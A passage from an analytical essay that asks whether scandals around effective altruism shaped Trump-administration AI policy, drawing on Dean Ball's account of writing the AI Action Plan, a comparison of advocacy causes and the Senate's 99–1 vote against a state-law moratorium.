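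EA's absence from the December order means little, since the White House needed grounds that a judge might accept, such as interference with interstate commerce. The speech and the Action Plan are better evidence because both could include political arguments. David Sacks, the White House's leading critic of EA, was one of the three officials whom Trump told to develop the plan. He had the opportunity to put his complaint into policy, but he made it on X and in podcasts instead.

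By September 2026 officials were attacking EA by name, but Trump's own reasons had hardly changed. He and his allies saw AI safety warnings as an obstacle to economic growth and the stock market, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

### Dean Ball's account

Public statements may leave out what officials said to one another. The most useful witness so far is Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who became the main writer of the Action Plan. He described the writing process at length in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a few weeks after leaving the White House in 2025.

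Ball recalled that Trump's objective for the plan was to "achieve American AI dominance" and added, "That's it. Period." He described the Biden order as "unpopular in Silicon Valley". He did not mention effective altruism or FTX, even when the interviewer asked whether the administration had been receptive to concerns about AI safety. He said he felt "great" about his earlier prediction that it might be, and that Republicans were "quite primed" to think about AI much as safety advocates do, because they also cared about keeping humans in control.

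His account is limited because he joined after Trump had revoked Biden's order and could not have witnessed that decision. He had also called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress, so colleagues who despised it may not have confided in him. Loyalty to Trump probably doesn't explain his silence about EA, since he later condemned the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic (Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*). By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI, which gives him a stake in the debate, but he gave the interview before that.

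Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he called AI's use in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously", according to the interviewer Rob Wiblin. Yet he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, that he opposes most regulation because he fears that by regulating we would "lock ourselves in" to a bad arrangement.

The credibility view assumes that officials who trusted the advocates would believe their warnings and would then regulate. Ball believed much of what the advocates said but still didn't want most of their rules, and his plan recommended research and testing instead. An administration of people like him might have given the safety movement no more than that even if its reputation had been spotless.

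### Advocates with no tie to EA

Other causes offer a rough comparison, since the administration had to decide what to do about them at the same time.

| Cause | Ties to EA | Main losses under Trump | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and civil rights | Few; some leading advocates opposed EA | Federal guidance on diversity; Colorado's law became a target | Very little |
| Consumer protection | Few | A review of Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden AI | Existing law |
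| Child safety | Few | Little | An exemption from the planned federal override of state laws |
| Catastrophic risk | Many | Required safety reports on powerful models | Voluntary testing; planned research on controlling AI |
| Limits on chip exports | Many | The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Plans for stricter enforcement |

People who worked on bias fared worst. Under the Action Plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in government that lists unconscious bias and transgender rights among its concerns (Computer Weekly). Smith points out that the administration's March 2026 legislative framework left out algorithmic discrimination. It also left out transparency, which safety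 groups wanted too.

More of the work on catastrophic risk survived. The Action Plan called for government tests of the most powerful models and a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI. To guard against engineered pathogens, it also proposed that federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It called for enforcing that rule, while other parts of the plan relied on voluntary cooperation.

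Timnit Gebru's allies, who thought EA dangerous, lost more than EA's own grantees did. This is strong evidence that ties to EA did not decide who lost. The comparison is imperfect because advocates of work on bias were associated with diversity programmes, which many Republicans already disliked more than effective altruism, a movement they may not have heard of. It also can't show how well catastrophic-risk work would have done without its connection to EA.

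Child safety mostly escaped the backlash, but the December order exempts it only from the draft law on preemption. The order does not stop the new task force from suing over a state's child-safety rules, or the Commerce Department from counting them as "onerous".

Neither child-safety groups nor researchers on bias had ties to EA, but the child-safety groups did well and the bias researchers did badly. Both results make sense if the administration protected causes its voters cared about and cut those they disliked. A supporter of the credibility view could say that child-safety groups did well because nobody distrusted them, but that would not explain why the bias researchers did badly.

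RAND and other groups with EA funding had argued for limits on chip exports, and they won one decision and lost another. The administration planned to enforce the limits more strictly and explore ways of tracking where chips were, to compete with China. But it also let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China from July 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was pressing officials to allow more sales and said that Trump answered his texts at any hour (Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI*). The advocates' reputation was the same in both decisions, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed.

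Some critics had better Republican credentials than any effective altruist and still lost. Steve Bannon called Trump's alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism" but did not persuade him to leave it. In July 2026, officials attacked Dean Ball's views on regulation, although he had written their plan (Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026)).

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

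In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz promoted a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

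The vote count overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. It was also not a vote for rules on catastrophic risk, which was not Blackburn's concern. But EA-funded groups had campaigned against the moratorium, and their involvement did not stop Republicans from opposing it too. Advocates with a damaged reputation could still win when their coalition partners had other reasons to agree with them.

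The vote is also a crude test of Sacks's campaign against the safety movement's donors, which he began that summer and renewed in November. Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, then tried to add similar language to the annual defence bill, and Congress rejected it again, according to Axios. Any votes won by blaming effective altruists were too few to get the language through Congress.

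### Without the scandals

Suppose Trump still wins in 2024, AI companies still lobby him, and China is still a rival, but Bankman-Fried runs an honest exchange, OpenAI's board keeps Altman, and nobody reports a scandal about EA's funding.

If FTX had not collapsed, advocates would have had a better reputation and probably much more money, since the FTX Future Fund would still have been open. But Republicans would have faced a very rich donor, known for supporting Democrats, who wanted AI regulated, and they might have turned against the movement sooner.

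Most of the large decisions look the same:

- *Revoking Biden's order.* Republicans had promised this before the election, for reasons unrelated to EA.
- *The Action Plan.* Ball did most of the research for it before he entered the White House, and Trump's goal was dominance. A more trusted movement might have got stronger language on testing.
- *The December order.* Trump wanted to override state laws, and Congress had refused to do so. The one law he named was about discrimination.
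- *The Pentagon's action against Anthropic.* Hegseth was angry about a contract and Anthropic's public refusal to change it.

The most likely differences are smaller. NIST might have gone ahead with its planned grant to RAND in late 2023, though the lawmakers' written objections could have applied to any group. Newsom might have accepted some of SB 1047's transparency rules a year before he signed SB 53, though he would still have had companies and donors to please.

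The renaming of the AI Safety Institute is harder to judge. Commerce's list of risks left out loss of control, possibly because an official associated it with effective altruists. But the following month, the Action Plan called for research on controlling AI, so the omission was apparently not settled policy.

Across the cases, scandals harmed people and organisations more reliably than they harmed policies. FTX's grantees lost their funding and Toner and McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board, but Biden's officials kept writing safety rules. Lawmakers' reactions varied. After the OpenAI crisis, some European legislators argued harder for binding rules because a company's own board had failed. After the funding stories, members of Congress demanded stricter standards of evidence from the advocates.

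The best remaining argument for the credibility view is that distrust of effective altruists may have helped to stop Congress from passing an AI law in 2023, when senators from both parties were working on legislation. Trump could not have cancelled a statute the way he cancelled Biden's order. If distrust did help to stop a bill, the scandals did far more damage than their timing suggests, because they left only federal safety rules that could be cancelled after the next election.

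No member of Congress is known to have said that this happened. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which has no connection to EA, so it would probably have failed to pass an AI safety law even without the scandals. But a small increase in the chance of a statute would have mattered more than anything else the scandals plausibly changed.
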